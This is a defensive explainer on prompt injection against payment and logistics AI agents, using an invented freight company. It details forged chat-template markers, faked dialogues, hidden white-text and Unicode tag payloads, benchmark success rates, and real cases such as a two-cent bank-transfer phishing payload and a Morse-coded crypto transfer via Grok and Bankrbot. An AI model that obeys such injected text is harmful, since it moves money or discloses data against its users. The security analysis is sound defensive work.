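# Prompt injection through formatting, inserted code and output changes in payment and logistics agents

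## How an agent reads text and how that text can take it over

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model act against the wishes of the developer or user it works for. In a simple chatbot, the damage often stops at a wrong answer. An agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until a task is done, and some of those tools move money or goods. OWASP, which ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023, according to *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct such text (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026).

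Payment and logistics agents constantly read untrusted text, meaning any text that someone other than the developer or the authorised user can write or alter. The part of this text that carries an attack is called the payload.

The example agent works for an invented freight company. It reads carrier invoices, delivery notes and emails. It pays approved carriers up to $2,000 per invoice, changes delivery addresses, and looks up parcels in a database. An attacker might want a payment for a shipment that never took place, a pallet of electronics sent to another warehouse, or a customer's address. The $2,000 limit does not restrict how many invoices the agent can pay.

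### The loop and the token sequence

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. With freight in place of code, it runs like this:

1. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the job and its rules, then a list of available tools, then the user's request, for example to pay this week's carrier invoices.
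2. The harness or the model's server turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or parts of words. The model generates more tokens in response.
3. If the new tokens form a tool call, a structured request that is usually in JSON, the harness executes it. The opening call here would fetch an invoice from the mailbox.
4. The harness appends the tool result, in this case the text of the invoice, to the prompt and queries the model again.
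5. The model generates the next tool call, perhaps a payment with the amount and account number from the invoice. The cycle continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call.

Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, which Bolin explains as a way to reuse earlier computation. This also creates a security risk, because a payload in one invoice is still in the prompt when the agent reaches the other invoices in the batch and can influence a payment to an unrelated carrier.

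Ordinary programs keep different kinds of input in separate channels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that an agent puts everything into one context. Separators divide the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's invoice, but do not isolate them by privilege.

Those separators are of two kinds, role markers and delimiters. Role markers are reserved tokens that mark whose message follows, and a chat template is the fixed format that uses them to join all messages into one sequence. OpenAI (2025) documented such a template, called Harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Harmony has five roles, ranked in this order when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. One marker opens each message, another divides its header from its content, and a third closes it. A tool result enters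 the same sequence under the name of the tool that produced it. Inside a message, the only separators are delimiters, such as the commas, line breaks, quotation marks and brackets that separate an invoice number from a remarks field.

Giving an invoice the lowest-ranked role may not ensure that the model treats it that way. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models track these roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to a short gardening conversation in gpt-oss-20b. The classifier assigned passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags,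 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, which shows that the style of the text affected the result more than the tags did.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose almost steadily with the same measure of confusion, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Role markers influence a model, and training can strengthen that influence, but these results are evidence against treating them as a security boundary.

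### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, would follow an instruction inside the passage instead of translating it. It did so even when a longer prompt warned it about such tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained that the problem mattered because developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

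That is direct injection, in which the attacker types to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker places the payload in something the model will retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. The paper demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion tools. The change matters because the attacker and the user are now different people, and the honest user does not know that the document contains an attack. In the example agent, a customer attempts direct injection by typing a false instruction into the parcel-query chat, while a carrier attempts indirect injection by putting one in the remarks field of an invoice, which requires no access to the agent.

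Damianakis and Psounis formally distinguish direct from indirect injection. The model receives a context *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the data, including tool results. Direct injection adds the attacker's text *x* to *u*, and indirect injection adds it to *d*. In both cases the attacker looks for the *x* most likely to produce a response that meets the attacker's goal. Damianakis and Psounis also report that model vendors give user messages a middling level of authority and give tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files none. Every successful indirect injection therefore gets the model to act on text that should have no authority.

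Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. Safety training gives a payment agent less protection because paying an invoice is a normal action, and it does harm when the invoice or the account is the wrong one.

The payloads have changed since 2022. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters have long used on staff. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up to a meeting and stated that the assistant had full authorisation. It worked in half of the test runs with one particular user request.

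### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Comparing the new attack with SQL injection, as Willison did, is still the quickest way to see what is unusual about it. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by joining fixed text to something a visitor typed, such as a username. If the visitor types characters that end the username field, followed by a command, the database executes that command.

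Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program supplies a query with a placeholder for the username, and supplies the username separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, even if it looks exactly like a command. This works every time because the parser follows a grammar that determines whether a quotation mark ends a string.

Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with instructions in one parameter and data in another. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate instruction and input fields, and the input field was still open to attack. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in JSON quotation marks, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got past them. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling separate parameters "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. He had already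 said in the second of the 2022 posts, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), that he didn't have a solution.

Given tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, P(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). Every earlier token can affect the result, whether it came from the developer or from a carrier. Delimiters, warnings and training all shift these probabilities, but none of them imposes a fixed rule on the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore advises against treating prompt injection as code injection and proposes the term "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix this flaw in conventional software,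 but according to the article, in a language model they can only make it less likely and limit the damage.

OpenAI takes much the same position. In December 2025 the company wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). It also says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, so there is some defence even without a full solution. David C advises planning for the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the freight company, that means planning for a stranger who can pay approved carriers, redirect shipments and search the parcel database.

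### Format, code and output

Three families of attack matter most for agents of this kind, and they differ in the component that they mislead.

An attacker can mislead the model by imitating the input's formatting. The attacker makes the payload look like text with more authority or a different origin, such as a notice from the dispatch office, a message from the user, or a second invoice record inside the remarks field of a genuine one. Damianakis and Psounis call this structural spoofing. The most literal version forges the role markers of the chat template, but the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that a close imitation can be enough to mislead the model.

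An attacker who inserts code is targeting an interpreter, which is any program that executes what it receives, such as a database engine, a command shell or a browser. The attack can succeed even if the model makes no mistake. Suppose a delivery note contains a parcel reference with a database command attached. The model copies the reference exactly into a lookup, and the database runs the command. The old cure works here because a database has a strict parser, so the company can block this attack with a parameterised query, even though the model can still be confused.

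Changing the format of an agent's output misleads its recipient, which may be a payment system, another agent or a clerk reading a summary. A payload might call for a different layout, an extra field or another way of writing numbers. If the agent writes $1,250 as 1.250, as much of Europe would, an accounting program that expects American notation will record $1.25. The Harmony documentation says that describing the required format in the prompt influences the model but does not guarantee compliance, and that developers must enforce the format while the model is generating. Even with enforcement, a correctly formatted payment request can contain the wrong account number.

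There is some evidence of this last family outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of payloads on real web pages, found that most were meant to replace the model's task, and that an important group were meant to force a particular style or format, or to corrupt the output. The payloads mainly targeted web crawlers and scrapers, so the proportions may well differ for invoices.

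Attackers combine techniques, and these three families don't cover all of them. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish six parts of a payload that can subvert a model: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily it can be read on inspection, the reason to comply, the situation it describes, and the form of the response. Format imitation belongs under apparent source, and output changes belong under form of the response. Inserted code has no class of its own because the scheme sorts text by its effect on the model, whereas inserted code does its damage in an interpreter. An agent could resist all three families and still follow an attacker's instruction in a polite email that gives a plausible reason for urgency.

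### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt and as a success, and these definitions differ between two public test sets from 2024.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each test assumes that the agent has already made the right tool call and gives it a prepared tool result containing the payload, so the agent does not run a whole task. For the 30 instructions that cause direct harm, such as a money transfer, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful tool call. The other 32 aim to steal data, and succeed only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker. The main reported rates exclude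 runs in which the model produced unusable output. When GPT-4 was prompted to write out its reasoning before each action, attacks succeeded in 24% of cases, rising to 47% with a standard override phrase in front of the instruction. These figures are now of historical interest, but the near-doubling from one stock phrase shows how much the wording of a test can matter.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs the full agent loop in four simulated environments: office work, Slack, travel and banking. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The banking environment pairs each of 16 user tasks with each of 9 attacker goals, giving 144 cases. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent elsewhere. Ordinary code then checks the state of the environment, including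 whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a payload that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo also reports how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, because an agent that refuses to pay anyone would be secure but useless. Later versions are larger. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs in version 1.2.1, with the growth in the office environment. None of the four environments involves freight, so the set is more relevant to the example agent's payments than to its address changes.

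Results from the same test set can differ substantially between implementations. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a re-implementation in a public library of evaluation code, lists GPT-4o at 47.7% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in its own run under the same named attack. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 7.3% and 8.5%. Buyers comparing vendors' percentages need to know which code produced them.

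A more serious weakness is that these tests usually use fixed payloads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an attacker that revises its text after seeing which attempts succeed. PIGuard, a filter designed to catch injections, had blocked every fixed payload aimed at a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28% of the time. Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action to whatever the agent read, as in "deal with whatever is in the carrier inbox", than when the user named the action, as in "pay invoice 4471". Open-ended requests like the first are the kind a freight company would buy an agent to handle.

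## Listing who can write into a payment or logistics agent

A payload has to reach the prompt before it can do harm, so securing an agent starts with a list of the ways in. Compiling it takes more patience than expertise in language models. The best person for the job is often whoever knows where the company's invoices, bank statements and delivery records come from. There are four steps:

1. List every field that the agent reads. A field is smaller than a document: an invoice has a number, an amount, an account number and a remarks line, and different people may fill them in. A log of complete prompts from real runs is the safest starting point, because it includes fields that nobody meant to pass to the model.
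2. For each field, name everyone who can create or alter the text, including people who would have to steal a password first.
3. Estimate what writing there costs them in money, access and risk of getting caught.
4. List the tools that the agent holds from the moment it reads the field until the run ends. The text stays in the prompt, so a payment tool that the agent uses twenty steps later still counts.

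A field can be removed from the list if ordinary code checks it before the agent reads it and allows only values that cannot contain a sentence. For example, an amount restricted to digits cannot contain an instruction, though it may still be false.

The table covers the example agent, on the assumption that the company starts a separate run for each job and gives that run only the tools for that job. One run pays invoices, another changes delivery addresses, and a third answers parcel queries. If every run had every tool, a driver's delivery note could lead to a payment.

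| Field | Who can write it | What it costs them | Tools the agent then holds | Worst result, and whether the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice lines | Approved carriers, and anyone who breaks into a carrier's mailbox | A contract or a stolen password | Pay, look up parcels | Payment to the wrong account; sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
| Payment references on the bank statement | Anyone who knows the company's account number | One or two cents | Pay, look up parcels | Payment to the wrong account; sometimes |
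| Emails | Anyone | Nothing | Pay or change addresses, depending on the run; look up parcels | Payment to the wrong account or a stolen pallet; sometimes |
| Delivery notes | Drivers, warehouse staff, recipients who sign for goods | A job or an order | Change addresses, look up parcels | A pallet sent to a thief; yes, until someone collects it |
| Carrier web pages | The carrier, anyone it allows to post there, and anyone whose imitation of the site the agent opens | Little or nothing | Look up parcels, reply to customers | A customer's address disclosed; no |
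| Database rows | Whoever first supplied the text, such as customers, carriers, drivers and other agents | Often no more than the price of sending a parcel | All of them, across the three runs | Any of the above |

The list for an agent in another trade needs different rows. For example, a shopping agent reads product descriptions and a purchasing agent reads product certificates, and sellers often supply both.

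### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

The payment-reference row has a precedent at a real bank. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack on the assistant in the app of bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. It went like this:

1. The attacker transfers €0.02 to a customer and puts the payload in the description field. The attacker has nothing more to do.
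2. The customer opens the app and asks the assistant an ordinary question, such as what their recent transactions were.
3. The assistant fetches the transactions, including the attacker's, and passes them to the model as part of the prompt.
4. The model follows the payload, and the assistant shows the customer a message that looks like the bank's own request to log in again.

The message is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or other details. Because it appears inside the bank's app and can mention the customer's real transactions, it is far more believable than an email from a stranger. The attack did not require the assistant to move money, so an agent that only answers questions also needs an inventory of who can write into it.

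A crude payload triggered Bunq's existing filters, but they missed one that resembled ordinary transaction text and contained none of the usual prompt injection phrases. The bank then changed the assistant, and the testers and the bank checked together that the changes had solved the problem.

This was a controlled demonstration without a victim. Blue41, the company that ran it, sells assessments and monitoring for such assistants, so it has a commercial reason to present the weakness as widespread. It gives no success rate. It has also published a version of the account that doesn't name bunq, so this case could easily be counted twice.

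However, Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a separate attack on the chatbot of another bank, which the security firm uses for its own business. European payment references hold at most 140 characters and exclude some of the characters that web code needs. The testers split their payload across two one-cent transfers and relied on the model to reassemble it. The intended result was more serious than at bunq, because the attacker's code would run inside the customer's banking session.

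In the recorded demonstration, the testers repeated some of the attack's instructions in the customer's question because they did not want to send many more test transfers through a live bank. The demonstration is therefore weaker evidence than the bunq test that a transfer alone is enough for an attack. The testers also got the code to run from a PDF invoice that the customer uploads, which is closer to the example agent's daily work.

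The bank fixed the flaw in July 2026, two days after the report. It had first classed it as one that users could exploit only against themselves. That would have been right if only the customer could write into the chatbot's prompt, but a list of everyone who could do so would have included other people.

### Text from the company's own database

Both assistants read the transfers from the bank's own records. Storing a stranger's text does not change who wrote it, so it is a mistake to mark such fields as internal, as people compiling an inventory tend to do. Access controls on the database do not help either, because the attacker's text enters through an ordinary form or payment.

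In the example, a customer might type a note for the driver into a web form in March. The form saves the note in the parcel record, and the agent reads it in June while looking up a late delivery. By then the note looks like any other row. To fill in the table correctly, the company has to trace each text column to the form, file or message that supplied it, then list who can use that route. It has to do the same for customer names, company names and street addresses as for remarks, since most web forms accept almost anything in those fields.

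### Web pages aimed at agents that can pay

Researchers know more about payloads on web pages than about those in invoices or bank transfers, mainly because they can search the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler had found on live sites by early July 2026.

One site posed as documentation for a programming library. It used text hidden from human visitors to tell agents that a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency, would fix an error. It also tried to sell the worthless licence to human developers. Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler's research director told SC Media that the small price may be deliberate, since sums of $1 to $5 are unlikely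 to trigger fraud alerts and fall within most agents' spending limits.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the genuine address. Two of the 26 models accepted it, each in a different test. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, no model accepted the imitation. This is a reason for the freight company to give its agent a fixed list of carriers' web addresses instead of letting it search. That would remove imitators from the table's web-page row, but anyone who can post on the real sites would remain.

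Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes two bolder payloads. One specified a $5,000 PayPal transfer and the steps for confirming it, and the other directed agents to a donation link. Sewani considers the PayPal text ready to use in an attack. That may be right, but the evidence is the text itself, and people also write such things as jokes. Another of the ten payloads sat under a comment labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as camouflage, though the label could equally be accurate.

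Larger searches support the less alarming reading. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) examined an archive of monthly web snapshots, each covering two to three billion pages. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to influence search results, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number and judged the attacks unsophisticated.

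*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the study of real web payloads, confirmed about 15,400 of them. None of its categories of payload objectives covers payments. In its tests of 13 models, at most 8% of attempts succeeded. In its main sample, site operators were responsible for 81% of payloads, people who supplied content such as job advertisements for 18%, and commenters and other users for 2%. An honest carrier's website may therefore contain a payload written by someone else.

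Both searches began with stock phrases, so they would probably have missed a payload like the one at bunq. They also could not cover private emails, invoices or bank transfers. Low numbers on the public web are mildly reassuring about the web-page row, but the freight company can learn very little from them about the other rows.

### Tools for sale and money lost

Attempted attacks are sometimes later reported as losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported caused financial losses. Zscaler's report does not establish this. It describes the results as "measurable real-world impact", but the payments it documents were made in Zscaler's own sandbox. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the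 site requested, and Zscaler suggests that these may have come from earlier attacks.

There is better evidence that criminals are preparing. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes sellers on closed forums who offer generators for injected emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The calendar version requires especially little action from the victim, because some calendars add an invitation before anyone accepts it, and an agent may then summarise it unprompted. Not all of the products look effective. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the payload in one PDF because of where it was placed.

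Proofpoint, which sells email security, attributes the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection to research and speculation. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. It cites one live case from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a scam page with text meant to get it past AI ad reviewers. Invoice-fraud emails with instructions for email agents appeared later, in October 2026, according to Trent's *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (2026). In the inventory, the toolkits mainly affect the cost column, because attackers who lack the skill to write payloads can now rent it.

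CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs a confirmed loss on May 4, 2026, from posts on X and the public record of the transaction. Bankrbot, an agent that transfers cryptocurrency on written request, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the chatbot Grok's. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The decoded text was a transfer request addressed to Bankrbot, which treated it as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker tokens worth between $155,000 and $200,000.

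A Bankr developer said that 80% of the money had come back. Recovering it depended on what happened after the transfer, because nobody can cancel a cryptocurrency payment once the network has accepted it.

### Text that other agents wrote

An earlier version of Bankrbot blocked this route by ignoring Grok's replies, but the developer later told users that the rule had been left out of a rewrite. A company should therefore repeat the inventory whenever it rebuilds an agent, and compare the new list with the old one.

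The row for Grok's replies is easy to fill in wrongly, because Grok produced the text but anyone on X could influence it by writing a post. In general, anyone who can write into an agent's input can also write into its output. An inventory that names "our customer-service bot" as the author of a field is incomplete unless it also lists everyone who can write into the bot's input.

Freight companies handle plenty of text written by software. A chatbot summarises a customer's complaint and saves the summary in the parcel record. A carrier's own agent drafts the covering email for an invoice. The example agent may keep notes from last week's run and reread them this week, so a payload could survive in the notes after the company has deleted the original invoice. Each of these sources needs an entry listing the people who can influence what the software writes.

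### Ranking the entries

A completed inventory can run to dozens of rows, so the company has to decide which to test and protect first. The order depends on who can write the field, what the agent can do after reading it, and whether anyone can undo the result.

It makes sense to rank entries first by the damage they could lead to, with those that could trigger expensive and irreversible actions at the top. Among entries that could lead to similar damage, those open to strangers go above those open only to known partners, because a carrier with a contract can be identified and would risk losing future business. The price of writing is a poor reason to move an entry down, because neither two cents nor $150 a month will deter someone who hopes for several payments of $2,000.

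Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the payment system, so the bank and the lawyers should confirm it. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, considers a very small firm whose agent settles invoices below £1,000. Hidden text in an invoice changes the bank details, and the agent pays a fraudster. UK rules offer two ways to recover the money, and neither clearly applies. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but a bank could argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. Banks must also refund certain victims who were tricked into authorising a payment, but the rules define this as deceiving a consumer and do not settle what happens when the fraudster deceives software. This second scheme covers only consumers, charities and microenterprises, so a freight company larger than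 a microenterprise would not be covered. Until the rules are clearer, it is prudent to enter "no" in the last column.

For the example agent, emails come first because anyone can send one for free and the agent reads them in a run where it can make payments. Payment references are a close second because they can reach the same payment tool, but a bank transfer leaves a record of the sender's account. Database rows are third because they reach all three runs. Invoice lines are fourth because they can do as much damage as emails, but fewer people can write them.

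The order of the last two, delivery notes and web pages, is a matter of judgement. The company could lose a whole pallet to a false delivery note, but staff can call the lorry back until someone collects the goods. A payload on a web page could disclose a customer's address, which is a smaller loss to the company but can't be undone. A company that ships electronics might rank delivery notes higher, while one that delivers medicines to patients' homes might rank web pages higher. If the agent gains the ability to buy things online, web pages move to the top of the list.

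The company can remove some high-ranking entries from the list. Blue41 advises against passing a field to an assistant unless the task requires it. The example agent reads the bank statement to avoid paying an invoice twice. For outgoing payments, the date, amount and recipient's account number may be enough to do that. If they are, the company can block the two-cent attack by removing the reference text before the statement reaches the model.

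## Testing for disguised and hidden instructions

Testing starts with emails and payment references because they are at the top of the freight company's list. Vendors train models to give tool results less authority than messages from the user, so attackers disguise a payload in either field as a message from someone more trusted. A member of staff who opens the email may also notice an odd instruction, so attackers try to hide the payload.

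### How a forged message enters the prompt

*MetaBreak* (2025) explains that the chat template puts every message between opening and closing markers, then opens an assistant message and leaves it unfinished so that the model continues as the assistant. The tokenizer then turns each genuine marker into a single reserved token with its own number, and other text into ordinary tokens.

Suppose a carrier's email contains the characters of a closing marker and an opening marker, followed by the name of the user role and a request to pay an invoice. When the harness places the email inside a tool message, the prompt, read as text, contains a tool message that ends early and a user message that no user wrote. Similarly, a quotation mark typed into a web form can end a database field early.

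This can go wrong in two ways. One is a bug in the application. If the software joins all the messages into one string before it converts them, the forged markers can become the same reserved tokens as the genuine ones. The model then receives what it would have received if the user had typed the request. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, report that vLLM, a common program for running models, treats markers in tool results this way. (The lead author is not the Zhan of InjecAgent.)

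In the other case, the tokenizer correctly breaks the forged markers into ordinary tokens, but the model still treats the text after them as a user message. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a simple rule would prevent this: find the most recent reserved marker and read the role next to it. Training rarely forces a model to learn that rule, because in ordinary conversations user messages also sound like a user and tool results look like data. A model can therefore do well in training by relying on these cues, but it fails when an attacker copies them.

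### ChatInject

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much forged markers add to an attack. They tested six models with public chat templates (Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok-2) and three with secret ones (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The attacker could alter a tool result but did not know the user's request or the system prompt.

The simplest payload was an instruction in plain text after a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions. A second version used the same words but put the phrase in a forged system message and the instruction in a forged user message. The other two payloads contained a faked dialogue of seven turns, once with the speakers' roles in plain words and once with forged markers. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, in which the attacker's instruction comes to seem necessary and the assistant agrees to carry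 it out. These are the average attack success rates for the six models with public templates:

| Payload | InjecAgent | AgentDojo (Slack, travel and banking) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 15.13% | 5.18% |
| Instruction with forged markers | 45.90% | 32.05% |
| Faked dialogue in plain text | 7.72% | 19.97% |
| Faked dialogue with forged markers | 52.33% | 38.97% |

The first two payloads differ only in their markers, so the markers account for the whole increase between them. Adding a forged fragment of the model's reasoning or a tool call usually raised the rate further. On InjecAgent, a forged tool call raised GLM-4.5's rate from 57% to 72%.

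The forged dialogue helps an attacker who can write to the agent only once and so cannot persuade it over several messages. In an email to the example agent, a forged user might ask what is holding up a shipment, a forged assistant might answer that a small fee is outstanding, and the forged user might then approve the fee.

The dialogue's effect varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, adding it to the forged markers raised the rate at which Qwen3 followed the instruction from 55% to 81%, but lowered Kimi K2's rate from 29% to 14%. Qwen3 also followed the plain-text dialogue 61% of the time, more often than it followed a bare instruction with forged markers, so a company that tests only forged markers would miss the weakness to plain-text dialogue.

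Forged markers barely affected Grok-2 on InjecAgent, where the attack success rate rose from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its template, which separates messages only lightly and has no strong role markers to imitate. That explanation fits the AgentDojo results less well, because the rate there rose from 6% to 19%, about the same level as GLM-4.5, whose markers are explicit. Choosing a model for its weak template would therefore be unwise.

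An attacker doesn't need the target model's exact template. Chang and colleagues compared templates by the similarity of their internal representations in a model, and found that payloads transferred better between similar ones. On AgentDojo, Kimi K2's template worked against Qwen3 47% of the time, while Grok-2's dissimilar template worked 19% of the time, barely more often than plain text. Public templates also worked against some models whose own templates are secret. The template from OpenAI's gpt-oss raised the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 6% to 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant on AgentDojo, where no template raised the success rate much above 10%.

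An attacker who cannot identify the model can put several templates into one payload. Chang and colleagues found that this worked better than plain text on all three models they tried it on, so keeping the model's name secret gives the freight company little protection.

Successful attacks often left the user's own task unfinished. Kimi K2 completed 72% of users' tasks when the payload was in plain text and 35% when it had forged markers. An unexplained rise in unpaid invoices may therefore be worth investigating as a possible attack.

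### Reserved tokens or ordinary characters

ChatInject changed the visible text of the payload and left the encoding to whichever provider ran the model, so its results could reflect a bug in the application, a mistake by the model, or both. Zhan and colleagues separated the two causes by giving models from four open-weight families the same InjecAgent text, with the forged markers encoded as reserved tokens in one condition and as ordinary tokens in another.

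Ordinary encoding takes between 7 and 33 more tokens, which might affect the model by itself. As a control, they kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the lengths matched. The measure of interest is

Δ = ASR(reserved, length matched) − ASR(ordinary),

where ASR is the attack success rate. Δ was between 39 and 66 percentage points on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, but only 8 on Qwen3-8B. That model, in its reasoning, still recognised the forged message from its text alone. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the gap widened to 50 points.

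Fixing the application would therefore have stopped much of the attack on three of the four. Edelman and colleagues reported less encouraging results in October 2026. Their payloads combined markers written in ordinary characters with text that read like a genuine user request, and they tested these on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a test environment covering bank accounts, email, calendars, documents and heating controls, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

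The attacker's tasks in that environment were as harmless as the user's, such as forwarding an email to a colleague, so their source was the only reason for a model to refuse them. Attacks succeed more often in this kind of test than in one with suspicious requests, but the design suits payment agents because their most harmful actions look like routine work.

For the more suspicious tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, Edelman and colleagues also measured how often each model obeyed when the user made the request directly. GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the injected requests and 49.8% of the direct ones, so the forgery worked almost as often as a real user request. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest relative drop, from 34.8% of direct requests to 22.0% of injected ones. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, whereas some real tools remove or escape some of them.

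The two papers probably disagree less than they seem to. Zhan and colleagues put the attacker's instruction in a forged system message, while Edelman and colleagues also imitated the way users write, which gave the model a second misleading cue. Writing style can be enough to mislead a model without any markers. Ye and colleagues inserted text in the style of a model's own reasoning into prompts and tool results, and succeeded 60% of the time against leading models that almost never followed the same requests without that text.

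Training a model to resist one cue does not necessarily help it resist the other. After Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitated content, forged structure still misled it. The freight company should test the two cues separately and then together.

### Text that people cannot see

A person reads an email as a mail program displays it, but an agent usually reads text that other software has extracted from the underlying file. The two versions can differ in several ways.

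The oldest way to hide instructions is through styling. A web page or an HTML email can contain white text on a white background, or text too small to see, and extraction software that ignores styling will pass it on. Spreadsheets can also conceal text, since hiding rows, columns and whole sheets is a normal feature. A carrier's rate table may look harmless in Excel, while a program that reads every cell also returns a sentence from a hidden column.

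Instructions can also be written in Unicode characters that are themselves invisible. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and its Tags block, U+E0000 to U+E007F, contains an invisible counterpart of each letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard. Most programs display nothing for these characters, but a model that receives them can read them as text. Microsoft (2026) explains that the block was originally for labelling languages and is now largely obsolete.

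Finding invisible tag characters in an email does not prove that someone is attacking an agent. On February 9, 2026, Microsoft's daily count of emails containing them jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million because of a phishing campaign that offered business loans. The senders had put single tag characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words, and the messages Microsoft examined contained no hidden instructions.

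Even hidden text that targets AI has mostly been aimed at filters. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, was seeing tried to make AI security tools classify an email as harmless. One technique Sublime describes is pasting in hidden text from a genuine newsletter. Such text contains no instruction, so it is debatable whether this counts as prompt injection.

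### The invoice emails of October 22, 2026

A campaign that Sublime observed on October 22, 2026, was closer to the freight company's problem. Trent gives the details from Sublime's findings. The emails went mainly to financial controllers, who supervise a company's accounts. They carried invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company, and the sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company. A false reply chain made the invoice look like part of an existing conversation, and a 10% discount that was about to expire gave the recipient a reason to hurry.

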